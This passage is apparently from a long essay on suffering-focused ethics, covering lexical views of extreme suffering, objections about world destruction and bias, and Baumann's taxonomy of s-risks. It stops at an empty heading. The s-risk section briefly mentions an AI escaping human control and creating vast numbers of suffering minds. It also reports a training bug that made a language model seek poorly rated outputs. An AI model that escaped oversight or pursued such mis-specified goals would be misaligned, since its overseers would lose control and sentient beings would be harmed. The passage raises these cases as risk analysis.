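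This helps with a problem for ordinary negative utilitarianism. If we add up suffering, enough pinpricks will be worse than torture. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used such a case against negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* points out that many lexical versions avoid this objection, although Gustafsson has another counterexample for those.

But lexical views have a problem with pains between the mild and the extreme. Suppose one person suffers for an hour at an intensity of 100, the level of the worst torture, while in another case ten people each suffer for an hour at 99. The second case seems worse, because the pain is barely milder and ten times as many people have it. A hundred people at 98 seems worse again. We can continue for 99 steps, until the intensity is only 1.

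| Step | People who suffer for an hour | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 (the worst torture) |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 50 |
| 99 | 10⁹⁹ | 1 (a mild headache) |

If every step makes things worse, then the end of the series is worse than the start, so 10⁹⁹ mild headaches are worse than an hour of the worst torture. That contradicts the lexical view. Anyone who also thinks that enough happiness could make up for the headaches must conclude that it could make up for the torture. Vinding rejects the claim about happiness and headaches too, since he doubts that we may impose even mild suffering on someone to make others happier.

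A defender of lexical priority has to reject at least one step in the series. If they reject the step from 63 to 62, then one person suffering at 63 is worse than any number of people suffering at 62, even though the two pains feel almost the same.

Vinding points out that the alternative is also strange, because it implies that some number of mild headaches would be worse than a full day in the brazen bull. Many people will agree that this is strange, but his critics suspect that the intuition comes from scope neglect, our tendency to disregard how many beings a problem affects. *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (Vinding, 2022) contrasts this with "intensity neglect". People who can't picture a billion headaches can't picture the worst agony either, so it isn't obvious which side of the comparison they underrate more.

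His most interesting reply is that the series may be impossible, because a small change in what causes a pain might produce a large change in how bad it feels. A spring pulls harder the further we stretch it, until it snaps and stops pulling. Atoms jump from one energy level to another with nothing in between. Suffering may jump in the same way at the point where we can no longer consent to it, in which case there would be no pair of neighbouring pains like 63 and 62.

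Vinding identifies no mechanism for suffering comparable to the one that makes springs snap. He cites a proposal that states of consciousness correspond to standing waves in the brain, which can change shape abruptly. Even if so, a jump can be large without being lexical. Two energy levels differ by a definite amount, so enough atoms at a lower excited level hold more energy than one atom at a higher level. In the discussion of *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a critic similarly argues that water and ice have different properties, but we can still compare their mass and temperature. If suffering became a million times worse at some point, we could repair the series by adding many more people at that step.

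Vinding also compares the jump to the first appearance of suffering. At some point a neutral state becomes a slightly bad one, and no number of neutral states is as bad as a slightly bad one. He asks why, if we accept this gap, we shouldn't accept another between mild and extreme suffering. The comparison fails because neutral states have no badness to add up. Each mild headache is somewhat bad, so it is much less clear why many of them should never add up to anything serious.

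Alternatively, the boundary might be vague. Simon Knutsson, whom Vinding quotes on this point, compares it to baldness. Some people are bald and others aren't, but no single hair makes the difference. Torture might likewise be worse than any number of headaches even if this priority begins at no exact point in the series. This is a good answer to the demand for a sharp line, but somewhere in the vague region we would still have to stop being sure that almost identical pain in ten times as many people is worse.

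Vinding adds that we don't need to know where the boundary is. We could, for example, assign a 2 per cent chance that it lies between 10 and 20 on some scale of severity, and a 3 per cent chance that it lies between 20 and 30. But then a pain at 25 has at least a 2 per cent chance of being above the boundary. If even a small chance of preventing suffering above the boundary takes priority over preventing any amount of lesser suffering, fairly mild pains will start to take priority too.

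Vinding mentions one more way to defend lexical priority. Each extra headache might add less badness than the one before, so that the total stays below some limit and never reaches the badness of torture. This is mathematically sound, but elsewhere he relies on Parfit's view that the badness of extra suffering never declines. To keep both, he would have to limit Parfit's claim to severe suffering and accept that the billionth headache hardly matters, although it hurts as much as the first.

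### Brief agony and small risks

Wherever the threshold lies, it has awkward consequences. If only the very worst torture counts, we should let billions of people suffer almost as badly to spare one person a moment of it. If the pain of a broken hip is enough, the view is hard to tell apart from negative utilitarianism in practice. Vinding suggests putting the threshold at suffering we can't consent to. He accepts that, in theory, a split second of such suffering is worse than any length of intense suffering that the sufferer can still endure.

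He accepts this because, by the sufferer's own judgement, some good could make up for the endurable suffering, but no good could make up for the unbearable moment. If the endurable suffering were worse, a good that made up for it would also make up for the unbearable moment, which contradicts the second judgement. So anyone who accepts both judgements should accept the conclusion. Vinding adds that the choice will rarely arise in real life, because intense suffering almost always becomes unbearable if it goes on for long enough.

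Readers who find this too extreme can follow Mayerfeld, who gives lexical priority only to suffering above a certain intensity and duration. Vinding suspects that we misjudge very short agonies because we imagine we could hold out for a second. He suggests multiplying all the durations by a billion, so that one second becomes more than thirty years. But the headaches weighed against the agony also last a billion times longer. If badness is proportional to duration, someone whose answer changes has misjudged either the original case or the multiplied one.

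Lexical views also have trouble with risk. The critic in the discussion of *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks whether anyone would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. If any chance of extreme suffering outranks any amount of milder suffering, it seems we should prefer the ten years. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that such views are open to "philosophical mugging". The phrase recalls Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an enormous benefit he almost certainly can't deliver.

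Vinding mentions that one could round very small probabilities down to zero. This would let one ignore a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but perhaps not the small, real chance that driving to see a friend will end with someone burning alive in a crash.

He also denies that his view would lead us to ignore mild suffering. Ignoring it would probably make us worse at responding to extreme suffering, and suffering that looks mild, especially in animals such as fish and insects, may be much worse. Where we can't tell how an act will affect extreme suffering, preventing mild suffering is still worthwhile. These are good practical reasons, but on the first two, mild suffering matters mainly because of what it might lead to or turn out to be.

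### From tortured lives to happy ones

Mogensen reaches a lexical conclusion without relying on judgments people make while in agony. His argument, circulated as a working paper in 2022 and published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024, starts from five principles about comparing populations. A "slightly bad" life here is one that is only just not worth living.

1. Completeness: of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.
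2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which outcome is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
5. Enough bad lives, even slightly bad ones, can outweigh any number of good lives.

Together, these imply that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives are added with it. Mogensen calls this view "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", although one can accept it without being a utilitarian.

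The proof starts from the assumption, which principle 4 allows, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, 1,000 slightly bad lives, then two would be no worse than 2,000, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts principle 4, so even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

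By principle 5, adding a trillion wonderful lives to the world along with some number of slightly bad ones, say a quadrillion, would make the world worse overall. But one tortured life is worse than a quadrillion slightly bad ones. Adding the trillion wonderful lives along with one tortured life must therefore also make the world worse.

Principle 4 is already a lexical claim, and anyone who accepts the series of milder pains will probably reject it. Mogensen adds that, given his other principles, if torture is worse than any amount of mild misery, then no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

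Mogensen's conclusion concerns whole lives, while Vinding's principle concerns moments. Someone who endures an hour of unbearable pain in an otherwise excellent life hasn't had a tortured life in Mogensen's sense, so his proof leaves open whether happiness could outweigh that hour.

Mogensen also doesn't find the conclusion plausible in its own right. He considers Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Readers often sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers are objecting to complicity in what the city does to the child. If the child lived in a far-off country, and rescuing her happened to require destroying Omelas, he would no longer feel that the city's happiness was too little to justify leaving her in misery.

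In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding replies that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst suffering, and that destroying a city may be bad for other reasons. He would rather ask whether to create the happy people and the victim in the first place. That question tests the principle better because Mogensen's conclusion is about adding lives.

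### What one must give up

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of abandoning transitivity. Abandoning separability could make the value of having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Completeness is easier to give up, because some populations may not be comparable. But even without it, the other principles imply that no amount of happiness can make up for some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. By one estimate, we should expect 10²⁸ future people, so ten billion would be one in a billion billion of them.

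One could reject principle 4 and hold that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, although Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say they can't see why it is repugnant. Someone might instead refuse to rank the two populations, but given the remaining principles, the sudden end of all sentient life would then be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however blissful the other lives were.

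One can reject the remaining principle, principle 5, by holding that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for more trivial goods and bads. An excellent life might score (1, 0) and a slightly bad one (0, −1). We add up each score separately, and the first total decides which outcome is better. One excellent life and a million slightly bad lives come to (1, −1,000,000), which is better than no lives at all. If a tortured life scores (−5, 0), six excellent lives will outweigh it. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a more refined theory of this kind.

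This view is a serious rival to Vinding's because it shares so much with it. Torture is still worse than any number of headaches, but the best things in life are comparable to torture in importance. Vinding would deny that any good is that important. He says that suffering can be too extreme to bear, but happiness can't be too extreme in any similar way, and that people in bliss aren't tempted to claim that their state deserves priority over everything else. That seems right about pleasure but is less convincing about love or loyalty, for which people do claim that they would go through anything.

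Principle 5 also affects how we judge the world as it is. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens alive at any time, and many wild animals die painfully soon after birth. These animals' lives may be slightly bad. Southan's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Mogensen's paper, explains that if they are, and principle 5 is true, it could well be better for all sentient existence to cease. If principle 5 is false, very good human lives might be enough to justify the bad ones.

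Mogensen thinks the biggest problem with his conclusion is that it seems to support human extinction, since some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives. He notes that one could avoid this by setting the threshold at a life so wretched that perhaps nobody will ever live it. Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, replies that the conclusion only compares tortured lives with good ones. Someone could accept it and still think that killing people or violating their rights is comparably bad, or that humanity will prevent more extreme suffering than it causes.

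## Objections about violence, world destruction and bias

Mogensen's worry about extinction goes back to a dispute from the 1950s. Karl Popper had proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. R. N. Smart answered in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would certainly reduce suffering. If we ought to minimise suffering, the ruler ought to use it, which Smart thought we would all call wicked.

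He drew similar conclusions about single killings. A painless murder would benefit the victim, and even a slightly painful one might, because the toothache and illness most people will suffer far outweigh a moment's pain from a knife. The victim's family might grieve, but a consistent negative utilitarian should think their grief irrational, and the state could keep order by licensing the murders.

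Popper also had principles about tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, which might seem to forbid the ruler from using the weapon. Smart replied that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there would be no long run after the weapon was used. This reply works only if Popper's other principles depend on his principle about suffering. Someone who thinks killing is wrong in itself can object to the weapon regardless of its effect on total suffering.

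### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

The objection reached many effective altruists through Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, which he published on his website in 2013 because some of his friends in the movement were negative utilitarians. Ord points out that Popper never was one. Popper meant the reduction of suffering as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, and he accepted that Smart's conclusion would follow if reducing suffering were the test of right action. Ord adds that a thorough negative utilitarian would support destroying the world even violently, since the violence would cause little suffering compared with everyday life.

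Ord then considers each version of the view, starting with absolute negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. He imagines a joyful utopia, free of suffering, whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly all their happiness and be left with muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this. Lexical negative utilitarians give happiness some value, but never enough to outweigh even the slightest suffering. If one inhabitant were going to prick a thumb on a rose, a lexical negative utilitarian would reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent it, even though that person thinks the scent of the rose is worth the prick.

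Neither case counts against Vinding's principle, because it concerns only extreme suffering and leaves open what else has value. Ord argues against views with a threshold with a version of the series of pains in which each is slightly milder than the last.

He thinks his best argument works against every version. People often accept some suffering to get something they want, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Suppose everyone could accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where a unit measures the effect on a person's own well-being. Everyone would be better off. But if suffering has three times the moral weight of happiness, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, and we ought to stop people from making it.

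A negative utilitarian might say that the units of happiness and suffering measure something other than well-being, but Ord doubts that any other suitable scale exists. If the units measured moral importance, a unit of happiness would matter as much as a unit of suffering, and negative utilitarianism would become classical utilitarianism.

This is a serious problem for anyone who simply multiplies suffering by a weight. Vinding can avoid it because he allows readers to limit his principle to trade-offs between different people, which would let people accept suffering for their own benefit. But the problem returns when we add risk. If a million people each accept a one-in-a-million chance of unbearable agony to get something they want, then on average one of them will suffer while the others benefit. The limited principle seems to forbid this gamble even though everybody wanted it.

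Ord also objects to what negative utilitarianism implies about death. Many negative utilitarians think that the average human life contains more bad than good. If so, he argues, a mother's death is astoundingly good for her, about as good as living the rest of her life in constant bliss. Her family's grief could hardly outweigh this benefit, especially since they would grieve almost as much if she died later. By the same reasoning, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives.

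Vinding answers this kind of objection by pointing to other effects of an early death. He cites a study by Rogers and colleagues, who found that parents who had lost a child were still more depressed than other parents an average of 18 years after the death. People who die early also lose the chance to reduce other people's suffering, and more wild animals may live and suffer in their place. None of these reasons for wanting the mother to live is about what she would lose by dying. Vinding concedes that his stricter views imply that staying alive is bad if one considers only one's own perspective, because it carries a risk of extreme suffering. He does not find this absurd, given how terrible such suffering is.

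Ord suspects that many people are drawn to negative utilitarianism by something else, such as concern for whoever is worst off. He suggests testing this by imagining a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose to help the wretched person cares at least partly about who benefits, not only about whether the benefit is relief from suffering. The test is useful, and it counts against some of Vinding's appeals to intuition. It has less bearing on cases like the torture broadcast, where the question is whether other people's pleasure can justify the torture at all.

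Ord's case is weaker when he says that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in the "negative utilitarian family". Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes such strong claims without caveats or any mention of publications that challenge them. But Arrhenius and Bykvist also endorsed the world destruction objection to strict negative utilitarianism, so they support a milder view.

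### Why Vinding would not destroy the world

Vinding concedes that, on his principle, it would in theory be right to press a button that painlessly ended all sentient life, if the only alternative were for life to continue with the extreme suffering it contains. A button that removed only the extreme suffering could be better still. He denies that the first conclusion is obviously absurd, and asks whether we would call it absurd while watching the being who is suffering most on Earth at this moment. He also asks whether we would press a button to create a world containing such suffering. He acknowledges that declining to create a world differs from destroying one, but thinks anyone who would hesitate to create such a world should also hesitate to call destroying it absurd.

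His first defence is that many suffering-focused views forbid destroying the world. Mayerfeld, for instance, thinks that no amount of bliss could justify allowing one being to be tortured for life, but he is sure it would be wrong to seek the end of sentient life, even painlessly. It might have been better if the world had never existed, but that doesn't entitle anyone to destroy it. The philosopher Clark Wolf suggests that a duty not to kill could override the duty to relieve suffering. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who destroys the world to an oncologist who gets rid of the cancer by killing the patient.

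These examples show that one can give suffering special priority without favouring annihilation, but they don't help with Vinding's stricter principle. If escaping extreme suffering comes before everything else, it also comes before the duty not to kill, so that duty can't rule out pressing the button. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism itself. He replaces its theory of value with one based on needs, including the need not to suffer, so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life.

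Vinding's second defence is that trying to destroy the world would almost certainly make things worse. An attempt would probably fail, and it would damage stability, compassion and people's willingness to cooperate with anyone who cares about suffering. Even if it killed every human, another civilisation might arise on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and cause more suffering than ours would have. Humanity might also prevent more extreme suffering than it causes, a point he repeats in his reply to Mogensen.

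He adds that people who dream of ending all suffering may be misled by proportions. In experiments, people are keener to help ten victims out of twenty than ten out of a hundred. Suppose one future would contain 1,000 units of suffering and another would contain a million. Eliminating all the suffering in the first would prevent 1,000 units, but eliminating just 1 per cent of it in the second would prevent 10,000. So a suffering minimiser should care more about making the worst futures slightly less bad than about ending a fairly ordinary one.

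This is a convincing reason for real people to leave the world alone. Smart's ruler is in a different position, because his weapon can't fail and nobody will be left to lose trust in him. Vinding suggests that even someone who only wants to minimise suffering should probably adopt a firm rule against trying to destroy the world. The rule would keep such a person from acting on a mistaken calculation, but it wouldn't make the act wrong in the rare case the objection is about, where the calculation is correct.

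### Whether classical utilitarians do any better

Vinding also argues that classical utilitarians cannot fairly raise the world destruction objection. He imagines a button that would subject every being to the worst possible torture for years, destroy them all, and then create a new world with enough pleasure to outweigh the suffering. Classical utilitarians would have to press it, while negative utilitarians would do so only if it prevented even more suffering.

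Knutsson (2019) gives the fullest version of this argument in *The world destruction argument*. He traces the objection to the Swedish writer Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own moral theory in 1955, three years before Smart. Knutsson collects five cases in which someone can kill everybody painlessly. Two count against negative utilitarianism and three against classical utilitarianism, which he calls "traditional".

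| Case | What the killing would achieve | Theory that approves |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | It ends all suffering on Earth | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | It prevents some suffering, perhaps mild and brief, in a near-perfect world | Negative |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | It prevents a future with more suffering than happiness | Classical |
| Suboptimal Earth | It makes room for new beings with slightly more well-being in total | Classical |
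| Suboptimal Paradise | It replaces people who never suffer with beings who are slightly better off in total | Classical |

A classical utilitarian might say that their theory justifies killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson replies that nobody has explained how to count the situations, and that in some of them only classical utilitarianism justifies the killing. Suppose the world's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and that killing everyone and replacing them with a larger population would lead to 1,000 units of happiness and 500 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 50 to 500, so classical utilitarianism would require the killing. A negative utilitarian would refuse because suffering would increase tenfold.

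Knutsson also thinks the world as it stands would be no great loss. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Both gave caged hens very low scores, −8 and −7, but for chickens raised for meat, one expert gave 3 and the other −8. Because the experts disagreed so widely, we can learn little from their ratings about how good or bad life on Earth is overall. If it is bad overall and will stay that way, classical utilitarians should approve of Smart's weapon too.

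He finds the classical verdicts worse because killing to prevent harm generally seems less objectionable than killing to bring about more happiness. We accept that a vet may put down an injured animal and that the police may shoot someone who is about to commit murder. But the vet spares the animal its own pain, and the person the police shoot poses the threat. Smart's ruler would mostly be killing innocent people who want to live, to prevent suffering that many of them would gladly put up with and that, in Paradise with Suffering, could be no more than an occasional headache.

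The reply that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice does little to help either negative or classical utilitarianism. Knutsson thinks that artificial intelligence with human-level abilities across many fields is one of the more feasible ways to cause human extinction. But such a system might spread into space and create vast numbers of sentient beings, which gives negative utilitarians a strong reason not to use it. Classical utilitarians might welcome those beings if they were sure to be happy, although Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach would plausibly be best for classical utilitarians too. He concludes that neither side has shown its theory is less likely to recommend killing everyone in real life.

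He is equally sceptical of utilitarians who say that good people should develop habits that would stop them from ever killing everyone, because the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard. And if so much were at stake, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president, to be ready to do it. This point also applies to the firm rule Vinding recommends.

Knutsson's argument requires only that the replacement cases be about as damaging to classical utilitarianism as Smart's case is to negative utilitarianism, even if they don't refute it. A classical utilitarian who dismisses them as too far-fetched would have to dismiss Smart's case as well. Even Gustafsson, a determined critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts this point about many common objections. The Center for Reducing Suffering quotes him as saying that they "have little force" when we compare the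 two theories.

Knutsson's argument therefore succeeds against Ord to the extent that Ord uses the world destruction objection to steer his friends towards classical utilitarianism. It does not answer people who think it is wrong to kill innocent people to improve the total, however the total is calculated. They can reject both classical and negative utilitarianism, and Knutsson has given them three more reasons to do so.

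The two theories also go wrong in different ways. When Smart's weapon threatens a happy world, classical utilitarians can say that the victims would lose many good years, which is at least part of what is wrong with using it. Strict negative utilitarians can't give this reason, because they give those years no weight. Knutsson accepts this consequence. He believes there is no positive well-being to lose, and says he has mainly felt relief even at the high points of his life. Readers who remember feeling more than relief will probably think the negative view misses something. In the replacement cases, classical utilitarians count what the victims lose, but they let the happiness of other beings make up for it.

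### Leighton's two points of view

In *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton presents the conflict as a continuing interplay between two standpoints available to all of us. One is that of an intuitive human being who wants to thrive and lead a meaningful life, and the other is that of a "detached, rational agent" who wants to prevent unbearable suffering.

The detached agent might well press the button, but the human being wants life to go on, and Leighton builds that wish into his ethics. He was already calling his position "negative utilitarianism plus" in *The Battle for Compassion* (2011), where he wrote that we should do our best to reduce preventable suffering but can still "categorically refuse to intentionally destroy the planet". This refusal is firmer than Vinding's because it would hold even if destroying the planet were sure to succeed. It also means that some beings will go on suffering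 unbearably so that the rest of us can live as we wish, which Leighton's detached agent would find hard to accept.

Leighton also challenges what he calls our existence bias. If our wish for life to continue is partly a bias, it's unclear why it should always take priority over preventing unbearable suffering. One answer is that people have to be able to live by their ethics. That may be a good reason to give the wish priority, but it doesn't show that the detached agent is mistaken.

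### Biases on both sides

Vinding uses existence bias to cast doubt on the objection. He takes the term from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks we will do almost anything to go on existing because evolution made us that way. If so, our horror at the idea of an empty world may reflect our biology more than the value of life. But evolution also gave us our horror of pain, and if an evolutionary origin makes the first reaction suspect, we need a further reason to trust the second. Vinding would say we know directly how bad suffering is, but many people would say they know just as directly that life is worth living.

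Vinding describes at least a dozen biases in his seventh chapter, including existence bias. Baumann also has a chapter on cognitive biases, and he mentioned wishful thinking, confirmation bias and scope neglect in an interview with Sentientism, a podcast and YouTube channel. Both authors use biases to explain why people who say they care about suffering give so little priority to preventing it. One reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that many of the biases Vinding lists apply equally to people who already agree with him.

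The charge is weakest against the claim that we look away from horror. Thinking about torture is painful, so we avoid it, and then we confidently say that other things can make up for it. Vinding cites research by Xiao and colleagues, who found that people generally make more sympathetic moral judgements after seeing others in pain or feeling pain themselves. Doctors also routinely underestimate how much pain their patients are in.

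We may be as bad at imagining great happiness as we are at imagining agony. Having just watched someone suffer does not necessarily make a person's judgement more accurate, and they might give more weight to joy if they had just watched a friend hold her newborn child.

Wishful thinking seems more one-sided. Hardly anybody wants it to be true that extreme suffering matters more than everything else, so Vinding infers that we probably resist the idea even when the arguments for it are good. He quotes Parfit's remark that self-interest distorted Nietzsche's judgement when he tried to believe that suffering is good so that his own would be easier to bear, whereas no similar motive distorts our belief that suffering is bad.

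But few of Vinding's opponents deny that suffering is bad. They disagree with him about whether anything can outweigh it, and people can have motives for believing that nothing can. Someone who has spent years working to reduce suffering may want to believe that no other cause is as important, and someone who is depressed may find it a relief to hear that happiness was never worth much. Vinding acknowledges that confirmation bias and the wish to agree with one's friends can favour his view, but thinks this is much rarer because so few people hold it. That doesn't show that the bias is weak in those who have it. Vinding, Baumann and the small circle of people they discuss their ideas with are among the most likely to have it.

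Scope neglect more obviously applies to both sides. Vinding points out that people kill more than 150 million land animals and more than three billion aquatic animals a day for food, and that we barely react because it happens every day. A classical utilitarian who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people can likewise complain that nobody feels the loss of a trillion happy lives. Correcting for scope neglect makes large numbers of beings count for more, whether they are happy or unhappy.

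Omission bias causes more trouble for Vinding. His case of the hundred dollars and the hour of torture suggests that we judge ourselves too leniently when we merely let suffering happen. In the seventh chapter he adds that one needn't hold a demanding moral theory to agree, since even a modest duty to prevent suffering when we can do so with little sacrifice would make our usual indifference a mistake. This is persuasive, but if omissions always counted as much as acts, failing to create happiness would be as bad as destroying it, and the childless couple would be blameworthy. Treating the two as equal would also undermine his first defence against Smart. Mayerfeld and Wolf can forbid the ruler to use the weapon because they think that killing people is worse than allowing suffering to continue. If that distinction is only a bias, the ruler who doesn't use the weapon is responsible for all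 the suffering that follows.

Several of the other biases concern how much suffering there is rather than how much it matters. We remember bad feelings less well than good ones, and we underestimate our chances of getting divorced or developing cancer. In a pilot study, Metzinger messaged students at random moments and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger says the result can't count as significant. A student may also decline to relive a dull bus ride without having suffered on it. Vinding makes a similar distinction when he looks for biases on his own side. He sets pessimism aside because it affects only our estimates of how likely bad events are, and says in the same note that this is true of optimism too.

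Mistakes about the amount of suffering can still have serious consequences. In a survey by the Sentience Institute, 58 per cent of American adults said that most farmed animals are treated well, although about 99 per cent of these animals live on factory farms. Learning the facts should make those people more concerned about animal suffering whatever moral theory they hold, but it needn't persuade them that happiness could never make up for that suffering.

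Vinding also suggests an exercise for noticing one's own bias, in which readers consider the idea that extreme suffering deserves our highest priority and notice whether they respond like an impartial scientist or like a political partisan who wants to discredit it. He admits that he was strongly partisan against the idea himself and in many ways still is. He recommends the exercise for any moral view, so readers who agree with him could try it on the idea that enough happiness might make up for an hour of agony.

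## What counts as a suffering risk

Baumann's definition of an s-risk requires suffering on an astronomical and unprecedented scale. He has used at least three benchmarks for what counts as "astronomical".

Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives two thresholds for how much suffering an s-risk must involve. He first quotes an older definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to all the suffering we should expect in the future. Later he says that it must vastly exceed all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. In a footnote to *A typology of s-risks* (2018), he compares it with current suffering instead and says it would have to be several orders of magnitude greater, perhaps a thousand times or more.

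These yardsticks can give different answers. If suffering on Earth had stayed at today's level for 500 million years, a future with a thousand times today's suffering would have to last 500,000 years to contain as much as the past. Under Althaus and Gloor's definition, the answer also depends on how much suffering the person judging expects, since a pessimist who already expects vast suffering will call an event significant only if it is much worse. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, Baumann says the exact threshold is "not so important" because it should be clear what kind of future he means.

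### Extinction and dystopia

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that killed everyone and left the universe empty would be an existential catastrophe, but nobody would be left to suffer. Baumann's example of an s-risk that isn't an existential risk is "suffering subroutines", useful computations that resemble the processes behind pain in our brains so closely that running them causes suffering. A thriving civilisation could run vast numbers of them and still achieve everything it hoped for. An artificial intelligence that escaped human control could be both kinds of risk, because it might end humanity's influence over the future and also create huge numbers of suffering minds.

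Whether s-risks count as existential risks depends on what humanity's "potential" means. If it means a future without severe suffering, then every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. Baumann describes both readings without choosing between them, while Daniel, in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk. It seems more useful to keep the two categories separate. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because reducing one risk may increase another, and a single label would make this harder to notice.

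A dystopia is a terrible society, but it need not contain astronomical suffering. Rozas cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most people are drugged and fairly content. Baumann's scenario of a future Hitler who permanently rules the whole Earth, perhaps with advanced technology, could be both a dystopia and an s-risk. Free and prosperous people who farmed animals on thousands of planets might cause astronomical suffering without feeling that they lived in a dystopia.

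### By-products, cruelty and nature

Baumann groups s-risks by how they would come about. An incidental s-risk is a by-product of something else. The people responsible don't want anyone to suffer, but they are indifferent to suffering or unwilling to pay for an alternative. Factory farming works this way, since people want cheap meat and the cheapest way to produce it is to keep animals in miserable conditions. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* reports that the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. It also gives slavery as a historical example, because slaveholders mostly wanted labour and ignored the suffering of the people they enslaved.

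Baumann suggests several ways this could happen again on a larger scale. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so negative signals might also help artificial systems learn, and sufficiently complex systems might suffer from them. An advanced AI might simulate human minds to study psychology or predict what people will do. Suffering could also be created for entertainment. People have enjoyed gladiator fights and public executions, and violent games would have victims if the characters could feel.

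Agential s-risks arise when somebody intends the harm. Baumann mentions sadists, people who hate another group, people who want revenge, and those who threaten to cause terrible suffering unless an enemy yields. He is particularly worried about narcissists, psychopaths and sadists who gain power, as some twentieth-century dictators did.

The line between these two categories isn't always clear. Someone who carries out a threat causes suffering deliberately but may only have wanted the enemy to give in. DiGiovanni also counts "near misses" as agential. In a near miss, an AI meant to reduce suffering tries to increase it because of a mistake in its training. He mentions a harmless case in which OpenAI wanted a language model to avoid responses that people rated poorly, but a bug made it seek them out. A system like this would aim at the bad result, although its makers would have caused it by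 accident. Keeping sadists out of power wouldn't prevent such an accident, so it matters whether the intention is the system's or its makers'.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Most wild animals face hunger, disease, injury or predators, and the same may be true on many other planets. Baumann would call the suffering incidental if humans caused it by taking wildlife to other planets. He thinks natural s-risks are less worrying than other kinds because we have found no life beyond Earth and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni points out that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens doesn't rule out sentient ones, and that billions of planets in the Milky Way might be able to support life.

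If animals are already suffering on other planets, "risk" seems an odd word for it. Baumann keeps the word for simplicity, and says the "risk" is then that we won't do what we could to help them.

### Unknown causes and unreachable places

Baumann's examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. Scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and the worst dangers of the distant future may be just as hard for us to imagine. He therefore separates known s-risks, which we can already imagine, from unknown ones. He also keeps his examples short, because a vivid story can make one scenario seem much more likely than it is.

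This is sensible, but it makes his claims harder to check. We can ask whether a particular technology is feasible or a particular motive is common, but we can't do this for a danger nobody has thought of. We have to estimate its probability from a general judgement about how often unforeseen things happen and how often they are terrible.

Baumann also distinguishes s-risks we could influence from those we couldn't. The universe is expanding, so some regions are too far away for us ever to reach, and he thinks suffering there is lamentable but not worth our effort. In a footnote, he mentions decision theories on which our choices might matter even there, if distant beings' decisions correlate with ours. An s-risk counts as influenceable if we could in principle do something to prevent it, however difficult. In his announcement, *New book on s-risks*, he describes a narrower focus on s-risks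 that are "both realistic and avoidable".

Finally, Baumann distinguishes s-risks by whether they affect humans, animals or artificial minds. This distinction is independent of the others, since a cruel dictator, for example, might torture people or simulations of them. Baumann concentrates on animals and artificial minds because he expects others to neglect them more, not because he thinks s-risks to humans are unimportant.

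### How technology raises the scale

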